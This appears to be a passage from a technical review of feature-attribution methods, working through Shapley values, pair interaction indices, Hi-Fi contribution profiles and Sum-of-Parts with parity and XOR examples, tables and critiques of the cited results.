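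*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar title but addresses a different problem. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear. The difficulty arises because several models fit the data about equally well, not because of what one model's scores leave out.

### Would a nonlinear method escape?

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the theorem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute it to overly general assumptions, and they keep linearity but drop completeness and dummy. Their framework includes scores that pass the local tests, such as the difference between the outputs on either side of the input, but the rule they suggest, which averages the output over the other features, fails them. With one feature, there are no other features to average over, so the score is the output at the input, which is 0 for all five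 models in the first table.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, instead blame linearity, because it creates a large space of games with zero scores. They study rankings, which users need when choosing the most helpful features to keep. They evaluate a ranking by switching the features on from first to last and adding up the game's values after each step. They prove that, for three or more features, all possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that any game can be changed to move all its best rankings into any chosen group without changing any Shapley value.

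They also found two four-feature games, by random search, in which adding scores has a perverse result.

| Game | Shapley values of features 1 to 4 | Ranking | Total for this ranking | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the two | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

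The Shapley values rank the features perfectly in each game, but their sums give the worst of all 24 rankings for the combined game. In that game, adding feature 1 first lowers the value from −1 to −5, and then adding feature 4 lowers it to −16. Adding feature 3 instead of feature 4 would have raised it to 10.

Li and colleagues propose approximating the masked game with an additive function and using its coefficients as scores. With squared error, the scores are linear in the game. They also allow other error measures, such as the largest error over all sets, which make the method nonlinear. In their experiments, these methods showed promise for ranking features when compared with semivalues.

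The impossibility proof still applies to them, however. If the masked game is already additive, the best approximation is the game itself, so each feature's score is its own contribution. The scores for the bent models are therefore the same as before. The egalitarian least core, an existing nonlinear rule that satisfies completeness, also gives these scores. It chooses scores so that no set of features is worth much more than its members' scores combined.

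The new methods do not reveal parity either. Let v be the masked game of parity with the opposite baseline, whose values are 1 and −1, and let A be any additive approximation. For n ≥ 2 features, the sum of v(S)·A(S) over all sets is zero, because A has no interaction terms. The sum of v(S)·(v(S) − A(S)) is therefore 2ⁿ, so the average size of the errors is at least 1. Setting A to zero makes every error exactly 1 in size, and it is the only choice that minimises the largest error or the sum of the error sizes raised to any power above 1. Every feature therefore scores zero, whether n is odd or even.

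## Three-input XOR and scores for pairs of inputs

Any method that gives each feature a single score must either divide a joint effect among those scores or lose it. Another proposal keeps linearity but adds interaction scores, which measure the joint effect of a pair or larger set of features. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, computed such scores for a language model that classifies film reviews. In a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818, and the model rated the review positive.

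### The discrete derivative of a pair

Let T be a set of features that contains neither i nor j. The discrete derivative of the pair in the context T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is how much the marginal contribution of i changes when j is already present. In an additive game it is zero in every context. In the usual interpretation, given in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a positive value indicates synergy, where the features contribute more together than separately, and a negative value indicates redundancy.

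With two features, the only context is the empty set. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the derivative is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses the sign to tell whether a model combines two trigger words in a clinical note by AND or by OR. The derivative in the empty context, which takes four evaluations, had the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases.

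With n features, a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, and the derivative can differ between them. An interaction index combines the derivative's values into one score for the pair.

### Three indices and the axioms that separate them

The best-known indices are Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999. All three satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and dummy for sets of features. Completeness can also be extended to sets, by requiring the scores of all sets up to a maximum order chosen by the user to sum to the change in output. If the maximum order is 1, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. For higher orders, the axioms don't determine a unique index, so each index needs a further condition.

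The Shapley interaction index uses a recursive axiom, which requires the score of a pair {i, j} to equal the score of i in the game where j is always present minus its score in the game where j is always absent. This defines all higher-order scores in terms of Shapley values, but the index violates completeness because the Shapley values of the single features already add up to the whole change in output.

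*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) replaces recursion with completeness and an interaction distribution axiom. The latter applies to a game that equals 1 when every feature in a set R is present and 0 otherwise. In that game, any smaller set within R must score zero if it is below the maximum size being scored. The effects of sets larger than the maximum therefore go entirely to sets of the maximum size. When the maximum is two, a single feature's score is its effect on its own, v({i}) − v(∅).

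Faith-Shap treats the scores as the coefficients of a function with joint terms up to the maximum order. Weighted least squares fits this function to the masked game, with an exact match for the empty set and the full set. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index of this kind satisfies all four axioms.

The table gives the weights that each index places on the two contexts of a pair when there are three features. The maximum order is two for the last two indices.

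| Index | Distinguishing condition | Complete | Weight with the third feature absent | Weight with it present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Recursion | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Interaction distribution | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | Best fit | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With more than three features, the weights of the first and third indices also differ.

The choice of index can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues consider a team of 11 people in which one person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group. One might expect scores of about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair, and Faith-Shap comes close with 0.95 and −0.091. The Shapley interaction index gives 0.5 and 0. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, so a user would conclude that pairs cooperate well. Shapley-Taylor scores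 each person at 0 because it uses only what that person produces alone.

### Three-input XOR with a uniform background

Suppose three-input XOR outputs 0 or 1, and absent inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability. As in the coding with −1 and 1, the masked game equals the average output, here 1/2, for every set except the full one, where it equals the actual output. Its Möbius expansion has a constant of 1/2 and one joint term for all three inputs, whose weight is +1/2 if the output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0.

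The discrete derivative of a pair is 0 when the third input is absent. When the third input is present and the output is 1, the derivative is

1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2.

Multiplying by the weights in the last column of the previous table gives pair scores of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4. The next table also includes the scores for other orders. All signs reverse when the output is 0.

| Index | Maximum order | Each input | Each pair | The triple | Sum |
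|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/6 | – | – | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | – | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The pair scores of the Shapley interaction index do not depend on the maximum order, but those of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do. With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor divides the effect of 1/2 equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives each pair more and compensates with negative scores for the single inputs, because this fits the game better. The sum of its scores is off by 1/12 for each set of one or two inputs. Shapley-Taylor fits the single inputs exactly but is off by 1/6 for every pair, which doubles the sum of squared errors.

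With a maximum order of three, both indices reproduce the Möbius expansion and assign the three-way effect to the set of all three inputs. Muschalik and colleagues note that indices of this kind return the Möbius weights whenever the maximum order equals the number of features. Users can therefore choose a higher order for a more accurate explanation or a lower order for a simpler one.

If the user stops at order two, the sign of the pair scores is misleading. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1 and all pair scores are positive, which suggests synergy. At (1, 1, 0) the output is 0 and all pair scores are negative, which suggests redundancy. But the inputs work together in the same way in both cases, and no input can replace another.

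### Different functions with the same pair scores

A single baseline can hide the three-way effect completely. For example, XOR, the majority vote and the average of the three inputs all rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1). Each table cell lists the score of a single input, then that of a pair and then, where there is one, that of the triple.

| Function | Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Both complete indices, order 3 |
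|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Majority | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1, −2 |
| XOR | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1, −2/3 | 1, −2, 4 |

The first two indices return the same scores for all three functions, as if each were additive. For XOR, the derivative of a pair is −2 when the third input is absent and +2 when it is present, and these values cancel because they have equal weight. For the majority vote, the values are 1 and −1, which also cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the majority function to criticize the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair a score of zero. With three inputs, the same criticism applies to Faith-Shap at order two.

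Pair scores can still reveal effects that single-input scores miss. The earlier model B has the same Shapley values as the additive model A, even though B contains the extra term 100·x₁x₂x₃x₄. With the same opposite baseline, every pair in A scores zero. Each pair in B scores 133.3 under the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor, and 80 under Faith-Shap.

Three-input XOR and model B illustrate a general pattern. With the opposite baseline, Shapley values are zero for parities of even order, while the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index, and those of Faith-Shap at maximum order two, are zero for parities of odd order. The derivative of a pair changes sign each time another feature of the parity joins the context. If the order is odd, every context has a counterpart with the opposite sign and the same weight, so the pair's derivatives cancel.

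Shapley-Taylor avoids this cancellation by weighting small contexts more heavily, but it still loses information. Ten features have 10 single-feature scores and 45 pair scores, all linear in the 1,024 values of the masked game. The games for which all 55 scores are zero therefore form a space of at least 969 dimensions, compared with 1,014 for the Shapley values alone.

### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

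Some related methods for pairs and groups also satisfy linearity. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives feature i a score, and the second determines how much feature j contributes to that score. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives it uses. Networks with ReLU units have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the method first replaces these units with a smooth approximation.

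Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a network that computes two-input XOR. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gave both features a score of 0 at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). Integrated Hessians gave different scores at these two points. At (1, 1), each feature had a score of 5.48 by itself, and the entries for the pair were −5.48, which cancelled the individual effects.

The method has the same difficulty with three-input parity as the other pair scores. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃ with baseline 0, each of the nine entries in its 3 × 3 table is one ninth of the output. The method therefore assigns a third of the output to single features, which have no effect on their own here, and the rest to pairs.

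*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposes Archipelago, a method that finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. It squares each pair's discrete derivative in two contexts, with all other features absent and with all of them present. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group S by v(S) − v(∅). For three-input XOR with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), each pair's derivatives in the two contexts are −2 and 2. Their squares cannot cancel, so the method correctly puts all three inputs into one group. The group's score is only the change in output, 1. The majority vote gets the same group and score.

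### A proof about signed pair scores

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use three-input XOR to argue that signed pair scores confuse different kinds of cooperation. They prove that, with a uniform background, such scores either erase the three-way effect or spread it over the pairs. As they state the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap erase the effect and return zero for every pair, while the Shapley interaction index spreads it and returns ±1/4.

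This is consistent with the pair scores of ±1/6 and ±1/4 that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return at maximum order two, because the proof in the paper's appendix relies on these indices keeping each effect at its own order. For three-input XOR, that requires a maximum order of at least three. At maximum order two, both indices belong in the second group. At maximum order three, the three-way effect is missing from the pair scores but appears in full as the score of the triple.

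Aghilar and colleagues describe their theorem as showing a failure on this one example, "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same problem when a masked game has joint effects of order three or higher but none of lower order. Other cases need their own analysis. The theorem does not show that a signed score is useless for two features that act by AND or OR, where the sign can be informative.

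### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar and colleagues' alternative gives each feature three numbers. It builds on *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), which splits leave-one-covariate-out importance into the same three parts and calls the method Hi-Fi. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends Hi-Fi to individual data points. Hi-Fi retrains a model for each set of features, whereas Aghilar and colleagues keep the model fixed and draw the absent features from a background distribution. Their version therefore measures what the fixed model uses, rather than what another model could have learned from the same data.

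Let L(C) be the average loss when the features in C keep their values and the rest come from the background. The gain from feature i in the context C is

L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}).

The profile uses the smallest gain over all contexts, the standalone gain (in the empty context) and the largest gain.

- The unique contribution U is the smallest gain.
- The redundant contribution R is the standalone gain minus the smallest gain.
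- The synergistic contribution S is the largest gain minus the standalone gain.

The three numbers in a profile add up to the largest gain. In three-input XOR with squared error, the loss stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are known, then drops to 0. Each input therefore has a gain of 1/2 when the other two are known and 0 otherwise, so its profile is (0, 0, 1/2).

The next table compares the profile of x₁ with the Shapley interaction score of a pair containing it, for inputs of all ones and a uniform background.

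| Model | U | R | S | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two-input XOR | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Three-input XOR | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The pair score has the same sign for OR and two-input XOR, but their profiles differ. The profile of XOR is the same at every input because the loss does not depend on whether the correct output is 0 or 1.

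This means giving up both linearity and completeness. The smallest and largest gains are not linear in the model, and neither is the loss. Completeness fails in three-input XOR because the largest gains sum to 3/2, while knowing all the inputs reduces the loss by only 1/2.

The profile also does not show which features work together. Every input of a parity function has the profile (0, 0, 1/2), whether there are two inputs or a hundred. Aghilar and colleagues also define synergy for pairs, as the largest positive discrete derivative of the loss reduction over all contexts. In three-input XOR, every pair has a synergy of 1/2, so the three-way effect again appears as three pair effects.

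Redundancy can also go undetected. In the earlier example, the target is the parity of x₁ and x₂, with outputs of −1 and 1, and a third bit copies x₁. With retraining, all three bits have the profile (0, 0, 1). x₁ and its copy therefore receive credit, whereas leave-one-covariate-out importance gives them none. But the profile does not show that either can replace the other, because neither has a standalone gain from which redundancy could be subtracted.

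### Tests on synthetic data, GPT-2 and chest X-rays

The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, so when there are many features, Aghilar and colleagues estimate the losses from samples, using an estimator they call Stochastic Hi-Fi. To estimate a discrete derivative, it uses the same background samples for all four losses, which usually makes their random errors partly cancel. The condition for this cancellation does not hold for three-input XOR, and the shared samples gave a slightly less precise estimate than independent ones.

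Their first test used small networks trained on synthetic data. On three-input XOR, they divided the total size of a feature's unique contribution and a pair's synergy and redundancy by the size of the pair score. The ratio was about 411 for the Shapley interaction index and 320 for Shapley-Taylor. These numbers do not follow from the theorem, because with a synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of ±1/4, the ratio should be 2. A ratio of 411 requires pair scores close to zero, which could result from averaging positive and negative scores over inputs. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about how much a score for an individual input leaves out.

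A second synthetic data set had eight continuous features with known roles: one unique feature, a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The estimated contributions correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for uniqueness, 0.91 for synergy between pairs and 0.85 for synergy of single features. The correlations for redundancy were much lower, at 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs. One possible reason is that the method analyzes a fixed network, and a network trained on two redundant features does not necessarily use them interchangeably.

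In the second test, the features were ten attention heads of GPT-2 small, which are components that move information between words. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears only once. An absent head produced its average output, and the loss was minus the model's preference for the correct name. Ten heads form only 1,024 sets, so Aghilar and colleagues could evaluate them all.

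Some heads that seemed useless or harmful alone were valuable in combination. One head that copies names had a standalone gain of −0.235 but a synergy of 1.018, so its largest gain was 0.783. Another had a unique contribution of −1.214, so adding it made the model worse in at least one context. The induction head, which continues repeated patterns, and the heads that suppress the repeated name had the strongest average synergy of any two groups, 0.383.

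The findings on redundancy are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues say that redundancy dominates among heads with the same role, but synergy was larger in their results for the ten heads. The name-copying heads averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and the suppressing heads averaged 0.200 and 0.039. When they included 26 heads, redundancy was slightly larger in both groups. The profiles of individual heads also changed, and one head's synergy rose from 0.586 to 2.560. A profile therefore depends on which other components count as features, partly because its extremes cover more contexts when there are more features.

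The third test used 880 chest X-rays with boxes marking the signs of disease, and the features were 196 image patches. The first measure in the table is the share of images in which the highest-scoring point lies inside the box. The second is the overlap between the box and the high-scoring area. The deletion score measures how much of the model's output remains as the highest-scoring areas are removed, so lower is better. GradCAM, a common method, computes heat maps from a network's internal activations and gradients.

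| Method | Point inside box | Overlap | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.269 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.114 | 0.294 |
| Random scores | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.309 |
| Plain gradient | 0.433 | 0.145 | 0.315 |
| GradCAM | 0.268 | 0.142 | 0.332 |

Stochastic Hi-Fi had the best deletion score. Aghilar and colleagues emphasize its improvement over GradCAM, but GradCAM did worse than random scores on this measure, and Stochastic Hi-Fi's lead over Integrated Gradients was smaller. For locating the disease, Stochastic Hi-Fi was about as good as GradCAM and clearly worse than the plain gradient at placing its highest-scoring point inside the box. Aghilar and colleagues attribute its limited spatial precision to the coarse grid of patches.

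With 196 patches, the method can sample only a tiny fraction of the contexts. As they point out, the sample may miss the context with the smallest gain, which can make the unique contribution look too large. It can also miss the context with the largest gain. For parity with a uniform background, a feature has a positive gain in only one of its 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts, the one where all other inputs are present. If the sample lacks that context, the estimated profile is (0, 0, 0), the same as for a feature that the model ignores.

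### The cost of higher orders

For n features, the number of possible scores of order k is n choose k. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Computing scores of any order exactly generally requires all 2ⁿ values of the masked game.

Sampling reduces the number of evaluations when the maximum order is low. To score pairs of words in 15-word reviews, which have 32,768 subsets of words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations to reach a given accuracy with Faith-Shap, about 2,800 with Shapley-Taylor, and about 4,000 with the Shapley interaction index. They attribute the difference to Faith-Shap's least-squares formulation, which makes better use of each evaluation.

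Another shortcut is to calculate interactions only among features with high individual scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues select words by Integrated Gradients, and the study of clinical notes is limited to the five top-ranked words, which takes 32 evaluations. This can discard the features that matter most for a joint effect. In two-input parity with the opposite baseline, both features individually score zero, so they would be among the last selected.

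Parity on n inputs requires scores up to order n. With a uniform background and outputs of 0 and 1, Shapley-Taylor at maximum order k divides the effect of ±1/2 equally among all sets of k inputs. For 20 inputs and a maximum order of two, each of the 190 pairs scores about ±0.003. At a maximum order of 20, the set of all inputs gets the whole ±1/2, but the explanation then contains 1,048,575 scores, all but one of which are zero. A user who knew in advance which set to examine would need only that one score.

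## Sum-of-Parts and scores for groups of inputs

A model can also learn which groups of inputs to score, as You, Qu and colleagues showed in *Sum-of-Parts* (2025). Their model computes its output by adding one contribution from each group of features, so the scores are part of the prediction. They call such models self-attributing neural networks. They argue for using groups by first proving that scores for single features cannot fit even some very simple functions.

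### Insertion and deletion error

Suppose the baseline is all zeros and each feature i has a score αᵢ. The insertion error of a set S is the gap between the summed scores of its features and the change in output when we add those features to the baseline. The deletion error is the corresponding gap when we remove them from the input. In terms of the masked game, with N for the set of all features,

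insertion error of S = | v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of αᵢ over S |,

deletion error of S = | v(N) − v(N∖S) − the sum of αᵢ over S |.

An additive model has scores that make both errors zero for every set, but the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) does not. Removing any one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature would have to score 1. Removing any two features also lowers the output by 1, so each pair of scores would have to sum to 1, which is impossible if each score is 1.

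| Scores | Deletion error, one feature | Two features | All three | Total over the seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (Shapley values) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The total of 2 is the smallest possible. The total is a convex function of the scores and is symmetric in the three features, so replacing unequal scores with their average never increases it. We therefore only need to check equal scores, and the best choice is 1/2 for each feature. These scores sum to 1.5, so they violate completeness.

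Insertion is much easier for this function. Scores of zero are correct for every set except the full one, so the total insertion error is 1 for a product of any length. You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping products to show that insertion can be hard too. They divide the features into three equal blocks, and each product contains the middle block and a different outer block.

The errors depend only on the scores, whatever method produced them. So a method that doesn't satisfy linearity but still returns one number per feature has the same limits.

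### What is proved and what is conjectured

Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum. You et al. use this method to prove lower bounds on the deletion error of a single product and the insertion error of the two overlapping products.

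They then computed the bounds for up to 20 features and fitted curves to the results. With each added feature, the fitted error grows by a factor of about 1.94 for the single product and about 1.22 for the two products. The paper states as conjectures that this exponential growth continues, but a conference poster by You and colleagues calls it a theorem.

For the single product, the symmetry argument above is enough to prove exponential growth. With d features and equal scores, the smallest total deletion error is

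(d choose ⌊d/2⌋) − 1,

where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. This gives 2 for three features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

The total grows so fast mainly because the number of sets doubles with each feature. The average error per set falls from 0.29 with three features to 0.18 with twenty. Most sets contain about half of the features, and with twenty features a score of 1/10 for each fits those sets well. But the same score is off by 0.9 when we remove a single feature, which is the change a user is most likely to ask about. For the two overlapping products, the average error is even smaller. With 18 features, scores of zero produce a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set.

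You and colleagues contrast their result with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which they describe as being about complex functions. The two results also concern different failures. The bent models in the earlier proof are additive, so their scores have no insertion or deletion error, whereas the scores for products have errors within the masked game because of the products' joint terms. You and colleagues call the features in a product "correlated", but their proofs involve no data, so they hold even if the features are statistically independent.

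### One group for each term

We can also assign scores to groups of features. When we insert a set S of features, a group's score counts only if S contains all of the group's features. When we delete S, the score counts if S contains any of them. For x₁·x₂·x₃, one group of all three features with a score of 1 fits every insertion and deletion.

You and colleagues prove that this works for all polynomials: one with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error. Terms that use the same features can share a group. For example, take

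2x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂ − 3x₃

at the input (2, 1, 1). The group of x₁ and x₂ scores 4 + 4 = 8, and x₃ scores −3. The proof relies on the baseline of zero, where a term disappears as soon as one of its features is missing.

The group scores are the weights of the Möbius expansion, also known as Harsanyi dividends. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) cites a proof that no other scores of this kind reproduce the model's output for every set of features. The number of groups needed therefore equals the number of nonempty sets with nonzero weights. Since the weights are linear in the masked game, exact group scores also satisfy the linearity axiom.

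### How the system works

The theorem does not tell us how to find the groups in a trained network. Sum-of-Parts learns to choose them, in three steps.

1. A group generator rates the features, which are patches of an image or pieces of words. It uses attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of an input to weight most. Each group consists of the 20% of features with the highest ratings in one such pass, and there are at most 20 groups.
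2. The original model h, which stays frozen, makes a prediction from each group with all other features set to zero.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1, and many of them are zero.

The output is the weighted sum of the group predictions:

f(x) = c₁·h(x restricted to G₁) + … + c_m·h(x restricted to G_m).

Training adjusts the generator and the selector so that this sum gives the correct answer. It needs no examples of good groups.

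The system is more restricted than the theorem, which allows groups of any size and scores of either sign. For example, if the frozen model computes the product of ten binary features, each group contains only two of them, so every group prediction is 0 and the system always returns 0.

### Accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested Sum-of-Parts on three tasks: classifying photographs (ImageNet-S), estimating two properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter (CosmoGrid), and judging whether an answer to a question about a text is correct (MultiRC). To compare it with ordinary attribution methods, they kept the 20% of features with the highest scores and gave only those to the frozen model. RISE, one of these methods, scores features by masking the input at random. FRESH is an earlier self-attributing design that predicts from a single group.

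| Model | ImageNet-S, error | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| RISE, top 20% | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, top 20% | 58.1% | 0.042 | 48.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |

Sum-of-Parts was the most accurate self-attributing model on the two image tasks and tied with RISE on the text task. However, its errors on the image tasks are nearly three times those of the original model.

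The comparison also favors Sum-of-Parts in some ways. Sum-of-Parts is trained on the task and can combine up to 20 groups, whereas the converted methods get a single group. On ImageNet-S, the error was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and it levelled off after five. SHAP also had only 20 model evaluations per image, which is very few for 196 patches.

The groups often coincided with objects. Their overlap with hand-drawn outlines in ImageNet-S was 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method. However, when people saw the groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted, they did about equally well with most methods.

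### Voids and clusters

In the cosmology task, the maps show how matter is distributed across the sky. The model estimates Ωₘ, the average density of matter, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly the matter is spread. Cosmologists want to know which structures in the maps these estimates depend on.

Many of the learned groups corresponded to voids, which are large regions of low density, or to clusters, where mass is concentrated. Voids had an average weight of 50.7% in the estimates of Ωₘ and 41.5% in those of σ₈, while clusters had 34.0% and 28.5%. Often a void had all the weight, which fits an earlier finding that voids matter most in maps with little noise.

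You et al. note that voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, which might explain part of the voids' advantage, and that real maps contain noise and measurement errors. The weights describe how Sum-of-Parts uses the maps, and the original network may use them differently. Sum-of-Parts has almost three times the original network's mean squared error.

### Building the sum into the model

The last step of Sum-of-Parts is a weighted sum over groups of inputs. Each group's contribution is the frozen model's output for that group multiplied by the group's weight, so the contributions add up to the prediction exactly. An attribution method applied to a finished model, by contrast, has to summarize a computation that was not designed as a sum.

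This guarantee covers only the new model, and the error rates on ImageNet-S imply that the new model disagrees with the original on at least 17% of the images. The guarantee does not explain how the frozen model combines features within a group, where they can interact in any way. It also does not cover the choice of groups and weights, which depends on the whole input. Changing one feature may change the groups, so a group's contribution need not equal the effect of removing that group.

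Critics had already identified this problem in earlier models that select part of the input and then predict from it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how a selector can compute an answer first and then pick the text that will lead the predictor to it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which the selector picks the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one.

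You et al. checked for such hidden signals by training other networks to guess a photograph's class from the positions of the selected patches alone. With the Sum-of-Parts groups, a convolutional network guessed correctly 0.10% of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, compared with 13.4% for the groups from one gradient-based method. But a simple linear classifier reached 2.62% with the Sum-of-Parts groups, about 26 times chance, so the positions do contain some information about the class.

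Parity shows that even a perfect result on this test would not be enough. Suppose the frozen model computes the parity of ten bits, coded as 0 and 1, and each group contains two bits. A generator that can compute parity itself could proceed as follows:

- If the number of ones is odd, the input contains at least one 1 and one 0. The generator selects one of each, and the frozen model returns 1.
- If the number of ones is even, the generator selects two equal bits, and the frozen model returns 0.

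The system is then always correct, but its explanation attributes the whole output to two bits, even though flipping any of the ten reverses the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the generator chooses evenly among the suitable pairs, the positions of the selected bits contain no information about the answer, so the test detects nothing.

### Few joint effects and many

Groups are most useful when a model has few joint effects. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the full Möbius expansion for three models that diagnosed breast cancer, rated film reviews and answered multiple-choice questions, each using about 20 features. A few thousand of the roughly one million possible weights were enough to reproduce the masked outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important weights belonged to small sets.

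When only K weights are nonzero and their positions are random, Kang and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to K times the number of features, instead of one for every set. A few thousand group scores are still too many for a person to read, so a usable explanation must omit most of them.

Parity is the opposite case. Substituting 1 − 2xᵢ for each coded input, as with XOR earlier, and converting the output to 0 and 1 gives

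½ · (1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2xₙ)).

Multiplying this out gives the Möbius weights mentioned earlier, (−2)ᵏ⁻¹ for every set of k features. With a baseline of zero and ten inputs all equal to 1, zero error therefore requires 1,023 groups.

| Features in the group | Number of groups | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 | −2 | −90 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 480 |
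| 4 | 210 | −8 | −1,680 |
| 5 | 252 | 16 | 4,032 |
| 6 | 210 | −32 | −6,720 |
| 7 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| 8 | 45 | −128 | −5,760 |
| 9 | 10 | 256 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 1 | −512 | −512 |

The absolute values of the scores add up to 29,524, while the scores themselves sum to 0, the parity of ten ones. The explanation is as long as a list of the model's outputs for all 1,023 nonempty sets, and harder to read. Inputs with fewer ones need fewer groups, because any group containing a bit at its baseline scores 0. The average over all ten-bit inputs is about 57 groups.

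Scores for single features do no better. For an input of ten ones, their smallest possible total insertion error is 512, an average of half a unit over the 1,024 sets. This average does not fall as the number of inputs grows, unlike the average deletion error of a product.

Accepting approximate sums doesn't shorten the list either. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved that a sum of these terms still needs one for every nonempty set, even if the sum only has to lie above a threshold for odd inputs and below it for even ones. If the sums for odd and even inputs must differ by more than 1, the weights for sets of k features must also average more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ in absolute value. They concluded that recognizing parity in this way is impractical. Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2008), in *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs*, add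 that the signs of the weights must alternate with the size of the set, as they do in the table.

These results apply to inputs coded as 0 and 1. If they are coded as −1 and 1 instead, a single term of the Fourier expansion replaces all 1,023 groups.

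## Explaining language models as sums of a few parities

The Fourier expansion can also be the explanation itself. Instead of condensing the masked game of a language model into one score per word, we can approximate it by a short sum of parities,

v(S) ≈ the sum of β_T · χ_T(S) over a short list of sets T,

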